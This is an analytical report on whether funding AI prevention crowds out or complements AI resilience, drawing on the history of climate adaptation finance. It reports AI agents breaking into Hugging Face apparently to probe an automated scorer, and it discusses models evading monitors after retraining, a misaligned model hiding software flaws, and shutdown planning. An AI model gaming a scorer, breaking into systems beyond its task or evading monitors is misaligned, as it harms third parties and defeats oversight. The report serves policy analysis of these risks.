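The shares alone can't show whether there is crowding out, crowding in or no effect. But the OECD series rules out the extreme case in which donors can't increase both adaptation and mitigation finance, even over several years. Since 2018, adaptation finance from rich countries has roughly doubled and mitigation finance has grown by more than half.

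### Money for AI

The AI record is shorter and harder to interpret. Governments, companies and the OpenAI Foundation have announced very large sums for resilience since October 2025, but the announcements combine money already paid, money only promised, and free services.

The largest comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that gained access to large resources when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, without saying how much each will get. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, gives a target of at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across those two causes, work on jobs and the economy, and community programmes. By mid-2026 the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, according to Zaremba. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion.

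In September 2026 OpenAI, rather than the Foundation, committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the commitment is subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, with training and technical support. The first recipients are American organisations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks.

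The following month, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will contribute £100 million over an unspecified period. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, separately pledged $250 million of computing for AI safety research in Britain.

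| Commitment (2026 unless stated) | Form | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, $25 billion (October 2025) | Pledge with no published schedule | Curing diseases, resilience and some prevention |
| OpenAI Foundation, over $130 million | Grants in preparation | Resilience and some prevention |
| OpenAI, $1 billion | Subsidised tools, training and support | Resilience |
| British government, £100 million | Money, over an unspecified period | Resilience |
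| OpenAI and Anthropic, up to £200 million | Credits, model access and support | Resilience |
| British government, £120 million | Money for the AI Security Institute | Both |
| Nvidia, $250 million | Computing | Mainly prevention |

The sum of the entries in this table would be large but mean very little, because only the British government's £100 million is both money and clearly for resilience, and nobody knows how many years it has to last. Biological threats also come mostly from human misuse and natural disease, so even this money does little against a misaligned system that breaks into computer networks.

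Credits may cost the giver far less than their stated value, so a billion dollars of credits could displace much less than a billion dollars of other spending. Suppose a security tool sells for $100,000 a year and costs OpenAI $30,000 to supply. If OpenAI gives it to a water utility that would never have bought it, the company announces $100,000 of support but gives up only $30,000 that it could have spent on alignment research. If the utility would have paid full price, the company gives up $100,000. Credits also use computing power, and when chips are scarce, a defender who scans a power company's software for weaknesses may be using chips that an alignment researcher needed.

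The timing of OpenAI's commitment is weak evidence about displacement. In August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was slowing the development of its models, a preventive measure, while it overhauled its research and training systems. The cyberdefence programme followed in September. The break-in probably made both easier to approve, just as the aid cuts reduced both kinds of climate finance. The British package likewise increased funding for both a resilience laboratory and an institute that does a good deal of prevention. Some displacement is still possible in each case, since prevention might have received even more if resilience had received nothing.

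Figures for prevention are older and smaller. The AI Security Institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. In 2024, the institute had announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic safety", which is closer to resilience because it aims to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It also funds biosecurity work, so it can move money between the two strategies on its own.

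The figures are least complete for the AI companies. Zaremba writes that they invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no amount. A company's accounts will rarely separate alignment from ordinary product development, because work such as training a model to follow instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, estimated organisation by organisation that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. If each of the 600 cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only an assumption, the total would be $240 million before any spending on computing. The field has probably grown since then, but the Foundation's first $130 million is still large by comparison, so it matters a great deal what the grants are for.

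### What the OpenAI Foundation counts as resilience

Much of that money could go to prevention, because model safety is one of the resilience programme's first four areas, alongside biological defence, cyberdefence and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba describes model safety as work on whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent. The Foundation plans to support independent testing, industry standards and alignment science. Nearly all of this work counts as prevention under the test used here, which is whether a measure changes the systems people build or release.

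If the $130 million were divided equally among the four areas, about $32 million would go to prevention. Another $32 million would go to research on children and teenagers, which has little to do with either preventing misaligned AI or making society resilient to it. But the Foundation had not published the division when it announced the total, so prevention could receive almost nothing or most of the money.

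The "resilience" label can hide displacement completely. If the Foundation moved $20 million from a plan to protect hospital networks to an alignment laboratory, prevention would crowd out resilience dollar for dollar, but the programme's "resilience" total would not change. The label can also suggest displacement that never happened. If the Foundation gave the laboratory $20 million of new money instead, the total would rise, and a critic might object that resilience was getting money that alignment needed.

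The categories also change. Taylor's earlier update listed three areas for the resilience programme, and cyberdefence was not among them. The Foundation treats the economic effects of AI as part of "the broader AI resilience agenda" but has given them a separate programme. A researcher comparing the programme's budget across years could mistake such a reorganisation for a change in priorities.

This labelling isn't necessarily meant to mislead. Bernardi and colleagues also placed alignment research among society's defences against loss of control, and a funder that wants AI to go well has little reason to care which heading a good project falls under. The labelling becomes a problem when people use the totals as evidence. Climate finance has a separate category for projects that serve both mitigation and adaptation. AI funders could easily adopt a similar category, and they could report alignment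 and testing on a separate line.

The Foundation's structure also suggests that alignment may not be resilience's main competitor for funding. Both fall under the same programme, which shares the $25 billion with medical research. When the budget is tight, the choice might be between a cyberdefence grant and an Alzheimer's study. As with aid budgets, a study that measured only losses to prevention could miss losses elsewhere.

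### Where the two fields need the same people

Funding can grow quickly, but the number of experienced researchers can't. A resilience programme that spends $30 million a year to hire 60 people away from alignment research removes a tenth of a field of 600, while one that spends the same amount on generators and spare transformers removes nobody. The displacement rate in dollars would differ between the two programmes only if the alignment laboratories also lost funding, even though a laboratory that can't fill its vacancies does less research on the same budget.

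The two fields overlap most in work that requires a close understanding of how AI systems behave. The same skills are useful for testing a model before release, designing software that monitors AI agents at work, and finding out what went wrong after an incident. Investigating a past attack is resilience work, but for six days METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face took three researchers away from their normal job of studying dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models. The interruption was short, and the findings were useful to prevention. If such incidents happened every week, investigating them would require a permanent team, and organisations like METR would be the obvious place to recruit it.

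Security engineers are also in demand on both sides. An AI company needs them to keep its test environments closed and prevent the theft of its models, and a bank needs them to keep intruders out. But there are far more security engineers than alignment researchers, so a new cyberdefence programme is less likely to exhaust the supply.

Senior managers and grantmakers are scarcer. Few people have long experience judging alignment proposals, and those who can do it well are also valuable to resilience funders. Zaremba came to the Foundation from OpenAI, and Jacob Trefethen, who heads its life sciences programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants. Neither move shows a loss to prevention, because Trefethen's grants were for science and health and Zaremba's new programme includes alignment.

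Most resilience work needs different people from alignment research. The British biosecurity laboratory will work with the national health security agency, a defence research laboratory and the medicines regulator, whose staff are mainly specialists in disease, drugs and weapons. A plan to restart a power grid by hand needs electrical engineers who know that grid. A hospital preparing to treat patients without its computers needs nurses and doctors to practise with paper records. Hardly any of these people would otherwise be doing alignment research, so hiring them might reduce the money available for prevention but would barely reduce the number of researchers.

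Overlap also matters less over several years, because higher pay and more jobs attract students. A programme that trains its own investigators could leave both fields with more people than before, though for the first year or two it would have to take experienced people away from research to teach them. The worst arrangement for prevention would be a large resilience programme that starts suddenly, pays well and hires only existing AI safety experts.

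### How funders could measure displacement

AI funders can estimate displacement more easily than climate researchers can, because there are few AI funders and they decide one grant at a time. A foundation that turns down good proposals usually knows which it would have funded next. If it set aside $10 million for resilience and recorded that $3 million of the best rejected proposals were for alignment, it could directly estimate a displacement rate of 0.3. The other $7 million might have gone to more resilience work anyway, or to medicine.

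Gifts with conditions would provide another test. Suppose a donor gives a foundation $10 million that it may spend only on cyberdefence. The foundation might then move $4 million of its own money from cyberdefence to alignment, because the gift has replaced it. In that case a gift for resilience would have increased spending on prevention. To check whether this happened, researchers would need to compare the foundation's planned budget from before the gift with its actual spending afterwards, with credits and cash listed separately.

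## How a focus on prevention can hold back resilience

Prevention can hold back resilience by using up money and skilled people. People who work on prevention may also discourage talk of protection if they believe it weakens their cause, and society may end up less prepared than it could be. Many climate campaigners held this belief for most of two decades.

### The taboo on adaptation

In the 1980s, people who discussed climate policy saw adaptation as an important option. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, describes how adaptation then became an embarrassment to advocates of emission cuts. It quotes a comparison with the religious right's distaste for sex education, which opponents feared would only encourage the behaviour they wanted to stop.

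Al Gore, later US vice-president, gave the best-known version of this view in 1992, when he called faith in adaptation a "kind of laziness". In 2008 he told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke (2008) welcomed the reversal in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. According to National Geographic's *Once derided, ways of adapting to climate change are gaining steam*, Gore added in a 2013 book that he had been wrong not to see at once that the world had to pursue both prevention and adaptation.

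Gore feared that adaptation would crowd out mitigation. Later experiments have not found that hearing about adaptation lowers average support for emission cuts, although they tested single messages rather than years of debate. Campaigners may therefore have left people less prepared by guarding against a loss of support that would never have happened.

Pielke, Prins and colleagues gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. Even rapid emission cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. More people were living on coasts and in dry regions, so the danger was growing whatever happened to emissions. And developing countries had begun to demand protection, notably in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

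The commentary also identifies a problem that could outlast the taboo. The UN climate convention treats adaptation only as a response to human-caused climate change, so every sea wall looks like a cost of failed mitigation. But warming is often a small part of the danger. In the Philippines, the sea was expected to rise by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by anywhere from several centimetres to more than ten. If the sea rises 2 millimetres and the land sinks 50, the sea accounts for about 4% of the change. Officials who think of floods as a climate problem may overlook the sinking land.

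Governments could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose that computer failures of all kinds cost a country's hospitals $100 million a year, of which misaligned AI causes $5 million, and that $10 million of training would halve losses of every kind. The training would save $50 million, so it is worth buying. But a ministry that counts only the harm from misaligned AI would see a saving of $2.5 million and reject the training.

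### What else delayed adaptation

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 but did not give adaptation the same priority as mitigation in the talks until 2010. *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the UNFCCC* (Singh and Bose, 2018) describes the main steps.

| Year | Agreement | What it did for adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Rich countries agreed to help vulnerable developing countries with the costs |
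| 2001 | Marrakech | Governments set up three funds that could pay for it |
| 2007 | Bali | It became a separate subject in the negotiations |
| 2010 | Cancún | It received the same priority as mitigation |
| 2015 | Paris | It gained its own article and a global goal |

The taboo was one cause of the delay. *Framing Adaptation to Climate Change* (Horstmann, 2008) reports that some negotiators thought a country that raised adaptation would appear undisciplined about cutting emissions. But Horstmann also describes several other causes. Rich countries pointed to scientific uncertainty about local impacts to justify waiting. Climate sceptics resisted planning for warming because it meant admitting that warming was happening. Oil producers tied help with adaptation to help with their own losses from lower oil sales, so neither could advance alone.

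Liability was another obstacle. While governments were negotiating the convention, small island states proposed an insurance fund to compensate countries for damage from rising seas, but rich countries were wary of anything that looked like accepting blame. Developing countries were in a weak position to insist, because many lacked experienced negotiators and technical staff, and some of the larger ones seemed to fear that accepting money would lead to demands that they cut emissions.

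Singh and Bose mainly blame rich countries' unwillingness to pay. They wrote for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, so they represent one side of the argument, but the timing supports them. The taboo had largely gone by 2008, and governments declared the two strategies equal in 2010, yet adaptation finance is still a small fraction of what developing countries need. If the taboo had been the main obstacle, much more money should have followed once it ended. The small island states had never observed the taboo, but their early request for a fund did not succeed.

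A focus on mitigation can also delay adaptation even when adaptation isn't taboo. After the convention took effect in 1994, negotiators spent several years on the Kyoto Protocol, which was about emissions, and had little time for anything else. The Protocol later financed one of the three funds, the Adaptation Fund, through a 2% levy on certain carbon credits. When the market for those credits crashed, this failure of mitigation policy also hurt adaptation, because the fund then had to rely mainly on voluntary donations.

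At other times, pursuing mitigation helped adaptation. Science Trends' *Global Adaptation Governance* summarises research by Nina Hall and Åsa Persson, who suggest that rich countries offered commitments on adaptation partly to persuade developing countries to commit to mitigation. The offers were vague and not binding, but rich countries might not have made any without the bargaining over emissions.

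The taboo probably delayed research and planning more than it delayed payments. To measure its effect, researchers could study what rich countries spent on protecting themselves, since that spending involved no foreign aid, liability or unequal bargaining. If the taboo mattered, countries with strong climate movements should have started this spending later than equally exposed countries with weak movements.

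### The chokepoint argument

A climate practitioner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), asks whether people who work on AI safety avoid resilience as people who work on climate change once avoided adaptation. Some do dismiss it, mainly because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to overcome any defence. But AI resilience has had rich and powerful supporters almost from the start, including the OpenAI Foundation and the British government, so it has never been taboo in the way adaptation was.

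Kapoor and Narayanan make a different argument, which does not depend on a taboo. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their case, together with their earlier essay "AI as Normal Technology", has five steps:

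1. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. For nuclear weapons this is enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no physical equivalent, and the techniques for building it are widely known.
2. Restrictions therefore buy little time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.
3. A government that wants more time has to keep tightening its rules, for example by licensing models and restricting those that anyone can download.
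4. Restrictions draw attention and political effort away from resilience.
5. When the restrictions fail, perhaps because someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, an unprepared society suffers more damage.

They support this with the history of computing. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. When malicious programs called worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, fixed weaknesses faster and paid people who reported them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

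Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that nonproliferation creates new weaknesses. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will rely on the same ones, and a single flaw will expose them all. Worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in this way in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer outside researchers with the access they need to study the models' safety.

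The fifth step is plausible, but it does not show that restrictions do more harm than good. Suppose a dangerous capability would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared society and $40 billion to a prepared one. If a government restricts the capability and neglects resilience, a failure of the restriction does $60 billion more damage than it would have done with preparation. But if the restriction has only a 20% chance of failing, the expected damage is $20 billion, half of what a prepared society would suffer with no restriction. Restriction alone is worse only if it has more than a 40% chance of failing.

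Kapoor and Narayanan's case is stronger over longer periods. A restriction with a 20% chance of failing each year has a 67% chance of failing within five years, which raises the expected damage to $67 billion. A government could therefore be right to rely on a restriction for one year but wrong to rely on it for five. Having both the restriction and preparation would be better over either period, so the question is whether the restriction prevents the government from preparing.

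### Do restrictions displace resilience?

Only the fourth step is about crowding out, and it has the least evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not name a resilience programme that a government dropped or reduced because of its efforts to restrict AI. They suspect that the United States has done little about resilience because its government is bad at ordinary policymaking. Resilience requires Congress to pass and fund laws and many agencies to cooperate. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made both harder. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency and auditing.

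If weak government is the cause, giving up restrictions would not produce better-protected hospitals and might leave the country with neither. Weak government would also explain why restrictions look attractive, since the executive branch can impose them by itself. Restrictions and poorly protected hospitals would then occur together without one causing the other.

Restrictions could still make the neglect worse. A president who has just blocked a dangerous model can tell voters the problem is solved, and legislators may then feel less pressure to pay for hospital security. Researchers could look for signs of this, such as a security bill that lost sponsors soon after a restriction took effect.

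A shared cause may also explain what Kapoor and colleagues describe in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics believe, as many AI executives do, that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles that slow other technologies. These critics concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. But people who think no defence could work would have little interest in resilience even if nobody had proposed a slowdown. Kapoor and colleagues do not reject prevention themselves. They include alignment among the defences they favour and accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time.

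The Hugging Face incident is more direct evidence that prevention can obstruct resilience. The company could not use commercial models to investigate the break-in because of their safeguards, so it turned to a model that anyone can download. A ban on such models would have removed that option too. The obstacle had nothing to do with budgets or political attention. Developers could reduce it by giving verified defenders versions of their models with fewer safeguards.

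The chokepoint argument is also mainly about misuse. A criminal who wants a capable model can wait a few months for a free one, so restricting the original achieves little. But a misaligned system can do harm before anyone outside the company has a copy, as OpenAI's agents did. Preventing that depends on how the few leading developers build and test their newest systems. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter, compared with billions of emitters of greenhouse gases. Limits on the leaders would not be enough for long, because other developers will reach the same level later, but far fewer developers can build the newest systems than can match last year's.

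Alignment research also restricts nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a policy more extraordinary if it acts against harms that have not yet occurred, limits people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. A research grant may anticipate future harms, but it limits no one and can go through an ordinary budget. Alignment research doesn't rely on a chokepoint either, because any developer can use a published method, though a careless one may not bother. It can compete with resilience for money and staff, but the chokepoint argument gives no further reason to expect crowding out.

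Kapoor and Narayanan give qualified support even to testing before release. They place voluntary tests low on their scale of extraordinary measures and say that, done well, these tests could give defenders more time.

The conflict is sharper over some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. They believe most of these policies, including early warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they cautiously recommend promoting competition and the open release of models, and concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Under the test used here, open release is a decision about prevention, because it changes which systems people release. A government that disagrees with them about superintelligence could reject open release and still adopt the rest of their programme.

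### Waiting for alignment

Gerrit Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that hopes for alignment may delay resilience. Großmann disagrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. That position treats alignment as a problem with a final solution, and Großmann makes three claims against it.

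The first claim is that alignment has no clear target. People disagree about values, and their values change. AI systems may also change them, so a system could alter the standard by which people later judge it.

Großmann also claims that, even with an agreed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can check every program for such a property. Training is also limited, because it rewards an imperfect measure of what people want and covers only a finite number of examples. Small failure rates add up too. A system that fails once in a million uses fails 50 times a day if people use it 50 million times a day.

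The third claim is that aligned systems can still do harm together. In an experiment Großmann cites, researchers built single agents and organisations of agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations were better than the single agents at achieving business goals but less ethical. Harm can also arise from how a system interacts with an institution. If software sends more police to a district, they will observe more crime there, and the software may respond by sending still more police, even if every crime report is accurate.

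Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution that may never come risks delaying measures that are already needed, and that resources should go into resilience now. Großmann still sees value in alignment research but says it should complement political and social measures, not replace them.

The second claim is a weaker reason to prefer resilience than it sounds. The mathematical results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that they do not rule out success with narrower systems and goals. Some of them also apply to resilience. The paper cites a proof that no monitor can always determine whether a sufficiently complex system's next action will cause harm. This is a problem for any plan to protect a power grid by monitoring the AI agents that use it. Backup equipment that people can operate by hand avoids this problem, but much of AI resilience does not.

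The third claim makes a better case for resilience, because it concerns harms that even successful alignment would not prevent. If a group of well-behaved agents overwhelms a public office with applications, the office needs a way to cope, however good the alignment research was. But such agents are not misaligned in the sense used here, so the claim is little help in deciding how to divide money between preventing misaligned systems and surviving them.

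The fact that alignment is insufficient also does not show that anyone is neglecting resilience because of it. Großmann gives no example of a government or company that postponed a protective measure because it expected alignment to make the measure unnecessary. Waiting for alignment without preparing would be less dangerous under the halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. Society would still need protection from existing systems, but more dangerous ones would not arrive in the meantime.

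### When a failure cannot be undone

Even if restrictions last only a few months, defenders can use that time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited access may help in the short run. Developers can use the time to test their models. A company that needs three months to test a new model for unintended goals can finish the tests without losing its lead if its rivals are six months behind, but it may cut the tests short if they are one month behind.

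Resilience also offers little protection against a system that could kill everyone or take control permanently. To prevent that, a government might reasonably restrict development before it has proof of the danger, because proof could come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this reasoning. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. Experts' estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong.

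Without reliable probabilities, however, nobody can show that the risk of an unrecoverable failure is high enough to justify limits or low enough to rely on resilience. The preference for policies that survive a mistake doesn't clearly favour resilience alone either. If a government relies on resilience and is wrong about superintelligence, the damage may be unrecoverable. If it restricts development and is wrong about the danger, medicines and other benefits arrive years late, and a few companies or officials may gain too much power. Those harms are serious, but a later government can usually change the policy, as the United States did with encryption.

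Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that governments seldom give up new powers willingly, and that each new technology would bring demands for more. A legislature could reduce that danger by making any limit on AI development expire after two years unless legislators vote to renew it. Before each vote, it could also require a report on what hospitals, power companies and banks had done to prepare, so that the limit could not become a reason to do nothing else.

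## How each can strengthen the other

A temporary limit on AI development can give hospitals and power companies time to prepare. Once they have prepared, a government can keep or tighten the limit with less burden on the public. Prevention and resilience can therefore help each other even while they compete for money and staff.

### Time for defenders

A developer that has built a dangerous model can release it in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners searched their own software with it before Anthropic offered such a model to the public. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Delaying public release is a prevention measure, and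 it should leave defenders with fewer flaws in their software. That would also help against misaligned systems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited unfixed flaws.

The delay from restricting a model lasts only until other models catch up. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between restricted models and models anyone can download as time for defenders to prepare. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, AISI put GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face later used to investigate the break-in, only four to seven months behind the best models. Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that such models may already have ended the defenders' advantage by June. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. If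 he is right, restricting it gave defenders no head start. But AISI counts Mythos among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, so a lead of a few months is more likely than none.

A few months is long enough to fix many flaws, but by November 2, 2026, maintainers had fixed few of those that Anthropic had found in open-source software, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
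|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because VulnCheck uses the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. On VulnCheck's narrower count, the number of fixes rose by 15 between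 September 8 and November 2, while Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but people still have to fix them. On one academic test, language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix in the programme's early months, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

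Defenders who control their own code have used the time better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using a public Claude model fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own software, according to Anthropic. Cornelißen points out that the public totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

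Open-source maintainers need fewer, better bug reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own service sent 120 checked reports to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of the flaws. The sample is small and comes from an interested party, but it suggests that careful checking is worthwhile.

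A developer that restricts a model could do more good by paying for repairs than by extending the delay. Suppose maintainers face 5,000 flaws and can fix 100 a month. They would fix 600 during a six-month delay and 1,200 if it were extended to a year. If the developer paid for enough help to triple their pace, they would fix 1,800 in the original six months.

The delay also protects people only from models that catch up later. If the restricted model were misaligned, its partners would have given it access to their most important code, and it could report some flaws while keeping others secret for its own use. The partners could reduce this danger by also searching the code with another developer's model.

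### Information for developers

Resilience work can show developers which failures to prevent by catching some that are too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing this. If hospitals give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. If staff notice one failure in ten and report half of those, the developer will receive a report about every two days.

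METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. This suggests a new test for developers to run before release, in which they give a model impossible tasks and check whether it attacks the scorer.

Incident reports are much less useful if they describe only the damage. Suppose an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records. The developer needs better checks on customers if a customer told the agent to do it, but better alignment if the agent did it to finish an unrelated task. Investigators can't tell which happened without the agent's instructions and logs, which companies may be reluctant to share.

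A developer can also respond to a report in a way that hides the problem. For example, training the model until monitors stop flagging it may only teach it to evade those monitors. Testing the retrained model with a detection method that was not used in the training would help reveal this.

Gruetzemacher treats learning from an incident as part of recovering from it, so recovery continues after the systems are running again. Someone must also have the authority to act on what investigators learn.

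### Switching AI off

Preparation may make governments more willing to stop a dangerous system. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. The mildest affect no more than one data centre. Stronger measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet, and the most extreme cut off electricity and industrial production. Leaders should use a measure only when the damage from the AI system is at least roughly as large as the damage from the measure. If preparation reduces the harm from a shutdown, leaders can justify one against a smaller threat.

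Suppose a country's hospitals use an AI system to check prescriptions and read scans. Officials suspect that the system is misaligned and will kill 2,000 people if they leave it running. Without AI, unprepared hospitals would lose 40 patients a day. Hospitals whose staff have practised with paper records and can call in extra colleagues would lose 5 a day for as long as they can keep this up, and 40 a day after that.

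To minimise deaths, officials should order the shutdown once the chance that they are right exceeds the expected deaths from the shutdown divided by 2,000. The table gives the expected deaths and the resulting threshold.

| How long hospitals can work without AI | Ten-day shutdown | Thirty-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 400 deaths, 20% | 1,200 deaths, 60% |
| 10 days | 50 deaths, 2.5% | 850 deaths, 42.5% |
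| 30 days | 50 deaths, 2.5% | 150 deaths, 7.5% |

Preparing for a ten-day shutdown lets officials act when they see a 2.5% chance of a threat, instead of waiting until they are 20% sure. This could save the days or weeks investigators may need to become more confident. But that preparation helps much less if the shutdown lasts thirty days. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift emergency measures before removing the threat, they return to where they started, so a shutdown may have to outlast the visible emergency.

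The hospital also needs electricity. If the local power company relies on AI to match supply with demand, and its engineers have forgotten how to do this by hand, switching off AI could black out the hospital. The hospital's generator might have fuel for only a few days, after which practice with paper records would be of little use. Hospitals, power companies and fuel suppliers therefore need to rehearse together, with AI switched off at all of them.

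The most extreme measure would be to cut the power deliberately, to stop the computers that a misaligned system runs on. Gruetzemacher proposes physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and a restart procedure that requires two people to prove their identity in person. People would need food, water and medicine during the blackout. Researchers have studied how to feed populations after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their work.

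Being able to manage without AI also supports prevention before any emergency. If hospitals can easily replace a model, a regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw it, which gives the developer a reason to test it properly before release. The threat is less credible when thousands of hospitals have no alternative, because the developer can expect the regulator to hesitate.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders decide this way but gives no cases in which better preparation changed a decision. The events at OpenAI suggest that making a shutdown bearable isn't enough to get leaders to order one. The company didn't stop its tests in June, even though hardly anyone outside it would have suffered if it had. Automatic cut-offs, which Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental failures, don't need a leader's approval, but they are a poor choice for a national power grid because a false alarm could cause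 a catastrophe.

### Misuse of systems that obey

Success at alignment can increase the need for resilience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. Such a system might take power for itself if it is misaligned, or help its owners take power if it does what they want. An aspiring dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that pursues its own goals, so misuse on this scale requires a good deal of alignment.

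An AI system can contribute to harm without malfunctioning. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, the user supplies the harmful aim, and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. How much the AI helps depends partly on its reliability, which alignment research often improves.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same problem in methods that developers already use. In one common method, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. They use this to make models refuse dangerous requests, but also to make them more helpful. Anyone who can retrain the model can cheaply remove the refusals and keep the helpfulness. The researchers who developed a version in which an AI does the rating acknowledged that their method could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

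More alignment doesn't have to increase misuse. A system that gave weight to everyone's interests would refuse to help one group dominate the rest, at least until someone retrained it. The evidence that existing models enable misuse is also mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to people's plans for a biological attack, though they point to later signs that models are becoming more useful for this. They call their conclusion speculative and do not recommend giving up on alignment.

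If they are right, alignment replaces the danger of an AI takeover, which resilience handles badly, with the danger of misuse, which it handles better. They argue that society could do little to stop a sudden takeover by a powerful enough system. Misuse depends much more on social conditions, such as who has access to AI, what other resources they have, and how closely anyone watches them.

Alignment research can make resilience more valuable, so that the two are complements in the strict sense, if it increases the loss from misuse enough. Suppose misalignment causes an expected loss of $10 billion and misuse causes $4 billion. A resilience programme that prevents 10% of the first loss and 50% of the second is worth $3 billion. If alignment research then cuts the loss from misalignment to $2 billion but raises the loss from misuse to $7 billion, the total loss falls from $14 billion to $9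 billion and the programme's value rises to $3.7 billion. If the loss from misuse rose only to $5 billion, the programme's value would fall to $2.7 billion, and alignment and resilience would be substitutes.

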